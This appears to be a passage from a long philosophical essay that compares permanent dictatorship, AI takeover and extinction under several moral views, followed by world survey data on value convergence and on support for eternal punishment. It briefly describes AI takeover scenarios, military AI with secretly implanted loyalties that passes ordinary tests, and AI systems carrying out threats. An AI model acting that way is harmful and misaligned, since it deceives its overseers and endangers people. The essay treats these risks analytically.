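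How bad a tyranny could be also depends on how far it spreads. If value adds up across lives, a billion years of misery for everyone on Earth would be negligible compared with the loss of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's estimate, even if each miserable life were as bad as a life in the best future is good. A stagnant world tyranny would then be almost exactly as bad as extinction, because nearly all the loss comes from the good lives that never happen, and a tyranny would be much worse than extinction only if it filled a large part of the universe with suffering. On views that put a ceiling on value, the value of a stagnant world tyranny could fall well below 0.

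### Suffering on a vast scale

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the personality of rulers is an important source of this danger. They focus on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others to gain power, and narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy inflicting pain. Most people have some of these traits to a small degree, and Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who have at least some of them to an extreme degree.

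Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao enjoyed watching it. Hitler ordered that the executions of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 be filmed, and according to Albert Speer he watched the film repeatedly. Such people may be more likely than others to gain power, because they want it more and have fewer scruples about how they get it.

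Past sadists grew old and had to rely on other people. Althaus and Baumann imagine one who is immortal, has obedient AI, and controls first the Earth and eventually the observable universe. Nobody would be left to restrain him. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be more likely than an average person to torture enemies for entertainment. If people can create digital minds, a ruler could make as many victims as his computers could run, however few enemies he had.

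The evidence about personality is weaker than the examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann point out that historians and journalists may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Extreme ideology and political instability may explain the atrocities better. To support their view, they note that some leaders who rose to power in autocratic systems, including Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, enacted fairly beneficial policies and seem to have had kinder personalities. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war and the rise of a global totalitarian regime. Screening future leaders would also be difficult, because an intelligent psychopath can lie on a questionnaire.

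People could cause vast suffering without being sadists. Some people think the wicked deserve to be punished forever, and a ruler who agreed could act on that belief with a clear conscience. Indifference might also lead to vast suffering. Few people who eat factory-farmed meat want animals to suffer, but they buy it anyway, and a civilisation that found miserable digital minds useful could accept their suffering in the same way.

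Conflict could also lead to futures this bad. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be readier to make threats and less interested in compromise, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. They also worry that AI systems could inherit a willingness to make threats and carry them out. Two powers with advanced AI could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds, much as Alice threatened Bob's animals in the previous section's example. Even if neither power were a dictatorship, one could make such a threat and carry it out when the other refused to give in.

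Ordinary war adds to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an arms race could push governments to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and that each side might misjudge the balance of power. A nuclear war would be dreadful, though far short of suffering on a cosmic scale, and it might leave the governments that fought it much less willing to bargain.

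### How a small chance of a terrible future affects the average

Suppose that an ordinary human-led future is worth 0.5, and that one's own side has a 5% chance of ending in permanent tyranny while the rival has a 15% chance. The 15% is invented. The 5% is Caplan's estimate of the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. On Econlib (2008), he called such a regime "probably more likely than most people think". His estimate is only a starting point here because it includes regimes that eventually fall and doesn't specify who leads.

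The table varies how bad the tyranny is and keeps the probabilities fixed. Its last column uses the earlier racing example, in which the slow path has a 10% chance of AI takeover and racing cuts the rival's chance of leading from 50% to 20%.

| Value of permanent tyranny | Own side's future, on average | Rival's future, on average | Loss from rival's victory, as a share of the loss from extinction | Largest acceptable rise in takeover risk |
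|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 11% | 2.9 points |
| −1 | 0.425 | 0.275 | 35% | 10.3 points |
| −2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 67% | 20.8 points |
| −3 | 0.325 | −0.025 | 108% | 37.1 points |

A tyranny worth −2 is bad enough that a one-in-three chance of it, with a two-in-three chance of the best feasible future, is no better than extinction. If the chance of such a tyranny is 15% under the rival and 5% under one's own side, and their futures are otherwise equally good, the rival's victory is two thirds as bad as extinction. If the tyranny is worth −3, extinction is slightly better than the rival's future on average. Unlikely outcomes can therefore dominate the comparison, and the conclusion depends on the two quantities that are hardest to estimate, which are how bad the worst futures would be and how much more likely the rival is to cause them.

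The same arithmetic raises doubt about whether preventing extinction is good at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, grant that this isn't obvious while it is uncertain whether a future with humans would be better than one without them. They also consider what happens if we add up the welfare of the beings now alive and extrapolate.

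The claim that the future would be good on balance depends on ethical premises and on predictions about future civilisations, and critics can dispute either. Extrapolating from the present could easily give a negative total if farmed animals count for much. People who think that preventing terrible lives matters more than creating good ones need a much larger surplus of happiness before they call the future good. If humanity survives, future people could learn whether their civilisation was doing more harm than good and stop if it was, but in the worst futures cruel or careless people would hold that choice. Critics needn't conclude that extinction would be good. If the total is positive under some reasonable premises and negative under others, reducing the chance of vast suffering, or otherwise steering civilisation in a better direction, looks like a safer aim than merely ensuring that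 it survives.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reaches the stronger conclusion that the possibility of a very bad future is a reason to think human extinction may be the lesser evil. This conclusion deserves little weight by itself, because the team that wrote the paper began with little background knowledge and had committed in advance to arguing the critical side for a competition.

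Whether a future is worse than extinction can also depend on attitudes to risk. According to *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst cases, and some rules for doing so support hastening human extinction. One such rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. If tyranny is worth −2, the rival's future in the table has an 85% chance of being 2.5 better than that, so its value under this rule is −2 + 0.85² × 2.5, or about −0.19. Ordinary averaging gives 0.125, so the change of rule alone makes the rival's future worse than extinction. However, the scale's numbers come from ordinary averaging, so anyone using this rule would need another way to measure how bad tyranny is.

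### Racing to prevent a permanent tyranny

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. If so, and if a dictatorship with superintelligence could last forever, losing the race might be about as bad as extinction. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

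The lower rows of the table show why the case for racing can seem compelling even to someone who takes AI takeover seriously. If permanent tyranny is valued at −2, racing is better than the slow path as long as it adds less than 20.8 percentage points of takeover risk. The calculation assumes that racing leaves one's own side's chance of becoming a tyranny at 5%. If that chance rises above about 9%, racing is worse than the slow path even if it adds no takeover risk.

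A rise of that size is easy to imagine. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways in which AI could help a small group seize a country, including systems with secret loyalties. An AI used by the army might pass every ordinary test and still favour the official or company that had tampered with its training. AI soldiers with the wrong loyalties would fire on crowds when ordered to, which human soldiers have sometimes refused to do. Putting the most powerful AI into one government project also gives a would-be dictator a single target.

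In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario, based on Aschenbrenner's essays and Dario Amodei's writings, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. They say the project would have to avoid an authoritarian power grab, among other things. In their own judgement, its risks of harmful lock-in, war and loss of control are all high. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, and they favour an international halt instead.

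Caution could also lead to tyranny. Caplan feared that exaggerated worries about doom would lead people to accept a world government, which could then become totalitarian. An international body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project might be a step toward such a government, and Barnett and Scher see a middling risk of harmful lock-in even with the halt they prefer. Caplan put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if it doesn't fall at all. These are guesses, but the warning also applies to any country that tries to win the AI race by becoming the only power left.

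## How other moral views rank dictatorship, AI takeover and extinction

Most of the calculations so far include the lives that extinction would prevent. Many people give those lives no weight, or think something other than wellbeing matters most, and they may rank dictatorship, AI takeover and extinction differently.

Suppose that the eight billion people now alive have 40 years left on average. If they all die tomorrow, they lose 320 billion life-years. If a world dictatorship makes each of those years worth a quarter less, they lose the equivalent of 80 billion. Their loss from an AI takeover could range from almost nothing to the full 320 billion, depending on how the AIs treat them. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill around half of the people then living, which would mean a loss of about 160 billion if the survivors live as well as before.

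| Moral view | Permanent dictatorship | AI takeover that spares people | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | A quarter as bad as extinction | Almost as bad as extinction, if humans would have settled space and the AIs' own lives count for little | Worst |
| Person-affecting views | A quarter as bad as extinction | Better or worse than dictatorship, depending on how the AIs treat people | Worst |
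| Strong suffering-focused views | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction if the AIs' world contains much suffering | Least bad, once the dying is over |
| Rights-based and republican views | A wrong to everyone under it | Probably also a wrong, even if people are comfortable | Usually worst, if it involves killing |
| Survival for its own sake | A small loss if people still flourish | Depends on whether people keep their reason and culture | Worst, though a hellish tyranny may be no better |

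### Counting everyone who could ever live

On the total view, the dictatorship is a quarter as bad as extinction if it lasts forever, because it also makes every later generation's years worth a quarter less. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly treats a 0.00001% cut in every future person's wellbeing as about as bad as a 0.00001% rise in the chance of imminent extinction. By that rule, the permanent dictatorship is about as bad as a one-in-four chance that everyone dies soon.

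If the dictatorship ends when the people now alive have died, the loss is still 80 billion life-years. The loss from extinction is about 10¹⁸ life-years, using Bostrom's cautious figure of a population of a billion lasting a billion years. On these figures, the dictatorship is about a 12-millionth as bad as extinction.

On this view, domination does not in itself make a future worse. A dictatorship that supported twice as many people, each with a life three quarters as good, would be 50% better than the free world it replaced.

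Where a takeover ranks depends on what would otherwise have happened to the rest of the universe. Suppose the AIs let people live comfortably on Earth and keep everything else. Humanity loses very little if it would never have left Earth, but nearly everything if it would have settled the galaxies, because one planet's population is a negligible share of the lives that Bostrom thought possible. So longtermists who care mainly about who uses the universe's resources see little difference between a takeover that kills everyone and one that kills nobody.

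People who accept the total view have to judge how good the AIs' own lives would be. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who thinks AIs will live much better lives than people and concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up resources for them. To reject his conclusion, people who hold the total view have to argue that the AIs would have worse lives than he supposes, or no experiences at all.

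### Counting only people who exist

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses the term "equivalence views" for positions on which extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad. On these views, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died peacefully in old age. Torres mostly accepts this position but still thinks a violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill as many people. Victims who knew the whole species was dying would also suffer a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause.

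The dictatorship in the example is again a quarter as bad as extinction, but how long it lasts now matters much less. If people's remaining lifespans ranged evenly from 0 to 80 years, a dictatorship that fell after 40 years would be as bad for them as losing 60 billion life-years, and one that lasted a billion years would be as bad as losing 80 billion.

It seems odd to ignore people born later, who would also have to live under the dictatorship. Some person-affecting theorists can reply that it would not harm them. A dictatorship would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would never have existed in a free world. If their lives are worth living, the dictatorship has not made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers see it as a reason to reject simple person-affecting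 views.

Strictly applied, the same reasoning implies that it isn't bad to create people whose whole lives are torment. Many defenders therefore add that creating a miserable life is bad, even though failing to create a happy one isn't. On this view, a tyranny that makes its subjects' lives miserable becomes worse with every generation it lasts, and could easily be worse than extinction.

Whether a takeover kills people matters much more on these views than on the total view. A takeover that spared everyone could leave people now alive up to 320 billion life-years better off than one that killed them all. If the AIs fed and housed people and otherwise left them alone, a takeover might even be better for them than a dictatorship. In the earlier racing example, suppose the rival's future is worth three quarters as much as one's own side's. If a takeover is worth nothing, racing is justified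 only if it adds no more than 7.1 percentage points of takeover risk. If half of humanity would survive a takeover, with lives a quarter worse than under one's own side, the limit rises to 11.7 points. So people who care only about those now living can accept more risk from a race if they expect many to survive a takeover.

### Life extension

Superintelligence could greatly increase the number of years people have to lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching it would be best for people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. They would have about 1,400 if it led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance of killing everyone was above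 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

He leaves aside which country builds the technology. The table adds a dictatorship to his figures, with each year under it valued at three quarters of a year in freedom.

| Outcome for people now alive | Free-equivalent years left per person | Loss, as a share of the loss from extinction |
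|---|---|---|
| Freedom with life extension | 1,400 | 0% |
| Dictatorship that shares life extension | 1,050 | 25% |
| Freedom without superintelligence | 40 | 97% |
| Dictatorship that withholds life extension | 30 | 98% |
| Extinction | 0 | 100% |

A dictator who shared the medicine would give people now alive about 26 times as much good life as a free world that never developed it. If he kept it for his friends, everyone else would lose nearly as much of the life they could have had as they would through extinction. For people now alive, whether a ruler shares the medicine could therefore matter much more than whether he holds elections. Withholding it seems unlikely if it is cheap, though a ruler could threaten to withdraw it to keep people obedient.

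Life extension also gives people now alive a reason to fear permanent tyranny for their own sake. A person with 1,400 years left would lose about 10 good years to a dictatorship that fell after 40 years, but 350 to one that never fell. With such long lives, the person-affecting view and the total view imply similar conclusions about lock-in.

The 97% figure depends on generous assumptions. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. If people discount future years at 3%, one of the rates Bostrom uses in his later models, the limit for an increase to 1,400 years falls to about 44%. Many people also value extra years less the more they already have. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

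Some people think that about 70 years is enough for a full life. If so, extra centuries add little, and the comparison returns to roughly the original 320 billion and 80 billion life-years. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that old age seems unappealing largely because of illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

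In the fuller versions of Bostrom's model, waiting makes AI safer, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. For many of the model's settings, he recommends moving quickly until AGI is ready to deploy, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers study the actual system. People who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to make the best launch date earlier.

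Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that moves the world towards totalitarianism, and that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. By the table's figures, people now alive would lose more under a permanent ban than under a dictatorship that shared its medicine. On the total view, a permanent dictatorship would probably be worse than the ban if people could still reach the stars without superintelligence.

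The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush in *Full speed ahead*, and finds arguments for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply a particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and attempts to change it have other effects.

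### Giving priority to suffering

People who think that suffering matters much more than happiness may reverse the usual order. On what Torres calls pro-extinctionist views, going extinct can be terrible, but being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Schopenhauer thought life contained no positive value. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Simon Knutsson, who also gives priority to reducing suffering, writes that an empty world is the best possible one, although he wouldn't call it good.

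Other pessimists argue from the amount of misery in the world. Torres's long list of examples includes an estimated 50 million people in modern slavery and 735 million who are malnourished. This argument is weaker if technology can remove most of the misery, so someone could accept these facts and still hope for a better future.

Suppose that only miserable life-years count, and that they make up 2% of life-years in a free world and 5% under a dictatorship. Over 10¹⁸ life-years, the free world contains 2 × 10¹⁶ miserable years and the dictatorship 5 × 10¹⁶. Extinction would involve only 8 × 10⁹ miserable years even if everyone alive spent a year dying in agony, so on this view it is far less bad than either future. Who leads still matters enormously, because the dictatorship contains two and a half times as much misery.

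Milder versions of the view count each happy year as +1 and each miserable year as −*w*. If *w* is 10, a year of the free world is worth 0.78 on average and a year of the dictatorship 0.45, so replacing the free world with the dictatorship loses 42% as much value as extinction would. If *w* is above 19, the dictatorship is worse than extinction, and if *w* is above 49, the free world is too. Two people who agree about what would happen under each government could therefore still disagree about whether survival is good, if they choose different values of *w*.

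An AI takeover might rank close to extinction on such views if the AIs felt nothing and killed everyone quickly. It could be the worst outcome if they filled the galaxies with suffering minds.

Almost none of these writers supports killing people. Benatar accepts extinction only if it comes from people choosing not to have children, and rejects what he calls "killing-extinction". Someone can think an empty world would be best and still think it very wrong to take large risks with everyone's lives in an AI race.

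### Domination and rights

Republicans in political philosophy, who have no connection to the American party, think that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them. Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this idea. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and a dictatorship wrongs everyone under it even if it reduces nobody's wellbeing and so would count as no loss in the life-years example. AIs that kept people in luxury would have the same kind of power over them, though it is debatable whether an AI can wrong anyone.

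If wrongs added up across people, a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction, because it would dominate every generation, while extinction would wrong only the people alive at the time. Many rights theorists don't add up wrongs. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong, roughly, if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and this depends on the strength of each individual's objection. A person whom an AI kills tomorrow has a stronger objection than a person who lives to 80 under a ruler they can't remove. On this view, extinction by killing is usually worse than an ordinary dictatorship, but not worse than one that tortures people for life. Finneron-Burns has argued from contractualism that extinction would not be wrong if it didn't harm living people against their will.

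The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" is more defensible as a personal choice than as a policy. People may risk their own lives for freedom, but human extinction would also kill those who would rather live under a foreign government than die.

Rights also limit what governments may do to prevent a bad outcome. If China built a world dictatorship, China would be responsible for it. If the United States raced to prevent that and lost control of its AI, the United States would have killed people everywhere, most of whom had no vote on whether to race. A rights theorist can therefore think a Chinese-led future would be terrible and still oppose a gamble to avoid it. Most people accept wars of self-defence that kill some innocent bystanders, which is a good reason to accept some risk, but a race would put all of humanity at risk, including the people it was meant to protect.

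Republican views also reduce the contrast between the two human-led futures. If the United States used superintelligence to rule the world, it would have unchecked power over the roughly 96% of people who are not American, however free its own voters were. A republican could still prefer that to world rule by a party that answers to no voters. But the larger gain would come from preventing any country from having such power.

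### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Even if humanity survives, everyone now alive will die, many of them horribly. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them, and asks why that matters.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity's survival matters because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. People who cherish such things want them to last but needn't want more of them. Frick can therefore explain why it would be better for humanity to last a long time than for the same number of people to live all at once and then die out. On the total view, these two outcomes are equally good if people's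 lives go equally well.

Frick's view is probably the best philosophical support for the idea that it hardly matters which humans lead. It doesn't require filling the galaxies with people, so a civilisation that stayed on Earth could be doing very well. Neither an American-led nor a Chinese-led future seems likely to end language, music or science. But Frick also thinks people have to flourish, and that it isn't enough if the species "grimly soldiers on".

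Finneron-Burns replies that Frick conflates humanity with individual humans. Someone can treasure the Great Sphinx without wanting another one, because the Sphinx lasts by itself. Humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Anyone who wants humanity to last must therefore want at least some new people, though it is unclear how many.

She also gives three cases in which humans survive but, in her view, humanity doesn't. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone's life is wretched, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. She concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

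On her definition, a tyranny that ends human flourishing ends humanity just as extinction does. A milder dictatorship, in which people still fall in love and make discoveries, would not. The dictatorship that makes life a quarter worse is probably of this milder kind. Two human-led futures therefore differ little if people can flourish in both, but enormously if they can flourish in only one.

A takeover that spared people might or might not be better than extinction. Finneron-Burns suggests that people might become so dependent on technology that they lost their intelligence. People whom AIs kept as pets might lose theirs too. She also thinks that a civilisation of flourishing AIs with no humans in it would be no better than extinction. Bostrom and Ord would count some successors as part of humanity, so they might not call this outcome extinction if the AIs were the right kind of beings.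 Finneron-Burns accepts that it may make no difference to the universe whether humans or machines write music, but says it may matter to *us* because we feel kinship with our own species.

*Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Scheffler 2018) also starts from what people already value. People love humanity, and they value singing, friendship, jokes and family celebrations, all of which would disappear with it. Much of what they do seems worthwhile partly because others will carry it on. Scheffler wants the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", so survival under a brutal regime wouldn't satisfy him. His approach could also justify some national partiality. An American who treasures the US Constitution and a Chinese person who treasures the Chinese language and its literature could both have good reasons to rank the two countries' futures in opposite orders.

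In her review of the book, Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found a real alternative to the utilitarian account. She argues that his reasons of love and valuation mostly describe how people care, without explaining why they should. If his point is that future generations make our own lives more worthwhile, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give this benefit much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. She prefers the reading that people love humanity because they recognise that future people matter. If she is right, the ranking is again similar to the total view's.

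In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Frick and Finneron-Burns both deny that preventing happy people from being born is part of what makes extinction wrong. If people who might have existed had a claim to be created, extinction would be worse than either Frick or Finneron-Burns allows, and a bearable dictatorship would be better by comparison.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

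One way to handle moral uncertainty is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true. This is simple, but it ignores the other views, however much is at stake if they are true. Someone who is 51% confident in a person-affecting view would give no weight to future generations.

The obvious alternative is to average across the views, but the result again depends heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose someone gives 1% weight to the total view and 99% to a person-affecting view, and counts a life-year as equally important on both. Extinction loses 10¹⁸ life-years on the total view, or 10¹⁶ after the 1% weighting, while the person-affecting view adds only about 3 × 10¹¹. The total view therefore almost entirely determines the result, although the person is nearly certain that it is false.

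If extinction instead counts as a loss of 100 on each view, the weights matter much more. The dictatorship that makes life a quarter worse is a loss of 25 on both views if it is permanent. A takeover that lets everyone alive today live in comfort is a loss of about 100 on the total view and 0 on the person-affecting view. The takeover is worse on average than the dictatorship if the total view gets more than a quarter of the weight. Strong suffering-focused views don't fit this scale, because extinction isn't a loss on them.

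Delegates for the different views could also bargain, as in Bostrom's parliamentary model. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's suggests that the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in such a parliament rather than a complete theory. Its delegates would want the benefits of AI within people's lifetimes, while delegates for the total view would care most about avoiding extinction and lock-in. They might agree to develop life extension as soon as it was safe and to put off permanent decisions about world government and space. They would still disagree about how much extinction risk to accept for the sake of speed.

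No complete ranking of the three outcomes holds on every view, since extinction is the worst on the total view and the least bad on strong suffering-focused views. But on almost any view, a free future is better than a dictatorship of the same size and length that makes people's lives worse. Nearly everyone, including most of those who would prefer an empty world, also agrees that killing all of humanity would be very wrong.

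It is also hard to find a view on which a permanent world of wretched lives is better than extinction. Finneron-Burns considers whether the species has value apart from the people in it, which would make even a miserable human world good in one respect. But anyone who thinks this value outweighs the misery has to value the species more than the people in it.

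## What history and surveys show about values converging

Nobody can yet test whether Chinese and American people would agree after centuries of reflection, but social scientists have been asking people in dozens of countries the same questions for 40 years. Over that time the world became richer, better educated and more connected, which many scholars expected to bring values closer together.

### Four decades of survey answers

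The World Values Survey has run seven waves of interviews since 1981, covering 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Every wave includes the same 40 questions about values, such as whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities children should learn. Convergence can be measured by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging the answers for each country, and comparing how widely the averages spread in each wave. By this measure, countries' averages grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

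Variation between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest survey waves, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

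Support for these freedoms rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. Hong Kong and Canada both had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. But the two converged on whether children should learn responsibility. The share of people who thought so rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

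The overall divergence is much weaker than the most striking figures suggest. The average country's distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. The growth also slowed. Among 33 countries with answers from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, it was not significant between the last two decades. The addition of countries to the survey doesn't explain the divergence, which also appears among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. So values did not converge in this period, but that is compatible with the West having changed first and other countries following later.

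While values diverged between the world's regions, they became more similar among neighbouring countries. By the latest survey wave, a shared region or religion predicted similar values better than similar political rights did. This is some evidence that people's values depend more on their culture than on their form of government, though the two influences are hard to separate when governments shape cultures.

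National averages also hide disagreement within countries. Americans' views on political issues split into more clearly separate camps between 1988 and 2024, mostly between 2008 and 2020. The values of an American-led future would therefore depend on which Americans led it.

The survey doesn't measure what people would want if they knew far more, which is what the argument about convergence depends on. Respondents answer quickly, using what they already know, and the questions don't cover digital minds or the use of distant galaxies. Across the world, more educated people tend to be culturally closer to Americans. This is a weak hint that knowledge draws values together, but schools and universities may simply be passing on Western values.

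Many people also say that some kinds of knowledge wouldn't change their minds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by David Althaus and Clare Harris, gathers survey figures on this. About 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis say religion is always right when it conflicts with science. People might still change their minds if a patient and brilliant adviser talked to them for years, but nobody has tried it.

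### The survey on eternal punishment

Average values may matter less than extreme ones. In the earlier example, where a lottery picks the dictator, the average outcome is slightly worse than extinction if just 1% of people want hell for everyone else.

Delaney had argued that the moral ideas he favours, such as utilitarianism, are more common in the West. In the discussion of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that the West is also where more people believe that certain behaviour, and even certain thoughts, deserve eternal divine punishment. Dai said he was torn and might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, despite his family's history with it.

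Belief in hell is common in the United States, but believers don't necessarily want to build one. Evangelical Focus (2021) reported a Pew survey in which 62% of American adults said they believed in hell. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* covered a later poll of more than 3,000 adults, in which nearly 57% called hell a literal place of eternal punishment for some people. Christianity and Islam both leave judgement to God, and Althaus and Harris know of no serious theologian who has advocated creating hell with technology.

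In February 2026, Althaus answered Dai with a survey that asked about this directly. Its 3,082 adults came from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- if hell "didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", so that all evil people suffer extremely and for ever
- the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever"
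- the world should have such a system

As a check on whether they meant their ratings, participants also said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, with 11 options from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of all people deserve such pain forever. Althaus and Harris counted someone as a consistent supporter of a statement only if the person rated it at least 5, chose "Forever" and gave a proportion of at least 1%.

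They also discarded about two thirds of the sample. To stay in, people had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age. They also removed anyone whose figures for the proportion of people who deserve eternal pain and the proportion who deserve extremely happy lives added up to more than 110%. That left 1,084 people.

| Statement | Consistent supporters in the US, UK and Pakistan | Consistent supporters in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
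|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there isn't one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus summarised the figures on eternal punishment that interested Dai as roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans, although China is mostly atheist or agnostic. He wrote that, if the figures hold up, worries about eternal punishment count against a future dominated by China.

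Dai doubted the results because one table appeared to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal agony. He thought this so crazy that there had to be another explanation. Althaus replied that the table covered almost everyone, including people who had failed the checks. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the proportion at 10% or more. Dai answered that if Chinese participants had been so much more careless, those who passed the filters probably gave noisier answers too. He suggested using response times to estimate how many people were still answering carelessly.

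Harris said they hadn't recorded response times for individual questions, and she didn't accept the assumptions needed to model carelessness in other ways. She mainly argued that people answering at random would rarely count as consistent supporters, and that the results barely changed when she removed every attention check.

The arithmetic supports her. Someone clicking at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a given statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and would nearly always put the proportion above 1%. So only about 4% of random clickers would count. Adding such people to the Chinese sample would lower its figure of 16–19%. Careless answers would raise the figure only if they followed a particular pattern, such as always choosing the most extreme option.

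A more serious problem is that Althaus and Harris recruited the British and American samples through one online platform, Prolific, and the other four, including China's, through another, Positly. On Prolific, 39% of the Americans were atheist or agnostic. In an American sample from Positly, the share was about 14%, much closer to what representative surveys find. If religious people are more likely to want eternal punishment, the Prolific sample may understate how many Americans want it. The filtered sample is also small. If it were split evenly across countries, each would have about 180 people, and each percentage would have a margin of error of around five points either way. A real difference between China and the United States is possible, but this survey can't establish one.

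The survey's evidence that such views exist in both countries is stronger, though people may not have meant their answers as plans. Althaus and Harris point out that someone reading quickly might take the question as a chance to condemn evil people. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism, at 0.25.

If the answers are taken literally, a small difference between countries could determine whether the average future is better or worse than extinction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that heaven is worth 1 per person and hell −100, and that a randomly chosen citizen rules for ever. Suppose also that 17% of Chinese rulers and 12% of American ones would send some people to hell, and that the rest would create heaven for everyone. If the punishers condemned 1% of humanity, the average future would be worth about 0.83 under a Chinese ruler and 0.88 under an American one, a gap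 of about 6%. If they condemned 7%, a figure that a quarter of the whole filtered sample met or exceeded, the values would be about −0.20 and 0.15. The average future would then be worse than extinction under a Chinese ruler and better under an American one, although the difference in how many people hold the view would be the same.

Delaney suggested a useful follow-up in which a language model could talk with the consistent supporters, ask why they answered as they did, and gently nudge them towards views less tolerant of suffering. This would begin to measure how far people keep such views after reflecting on them.

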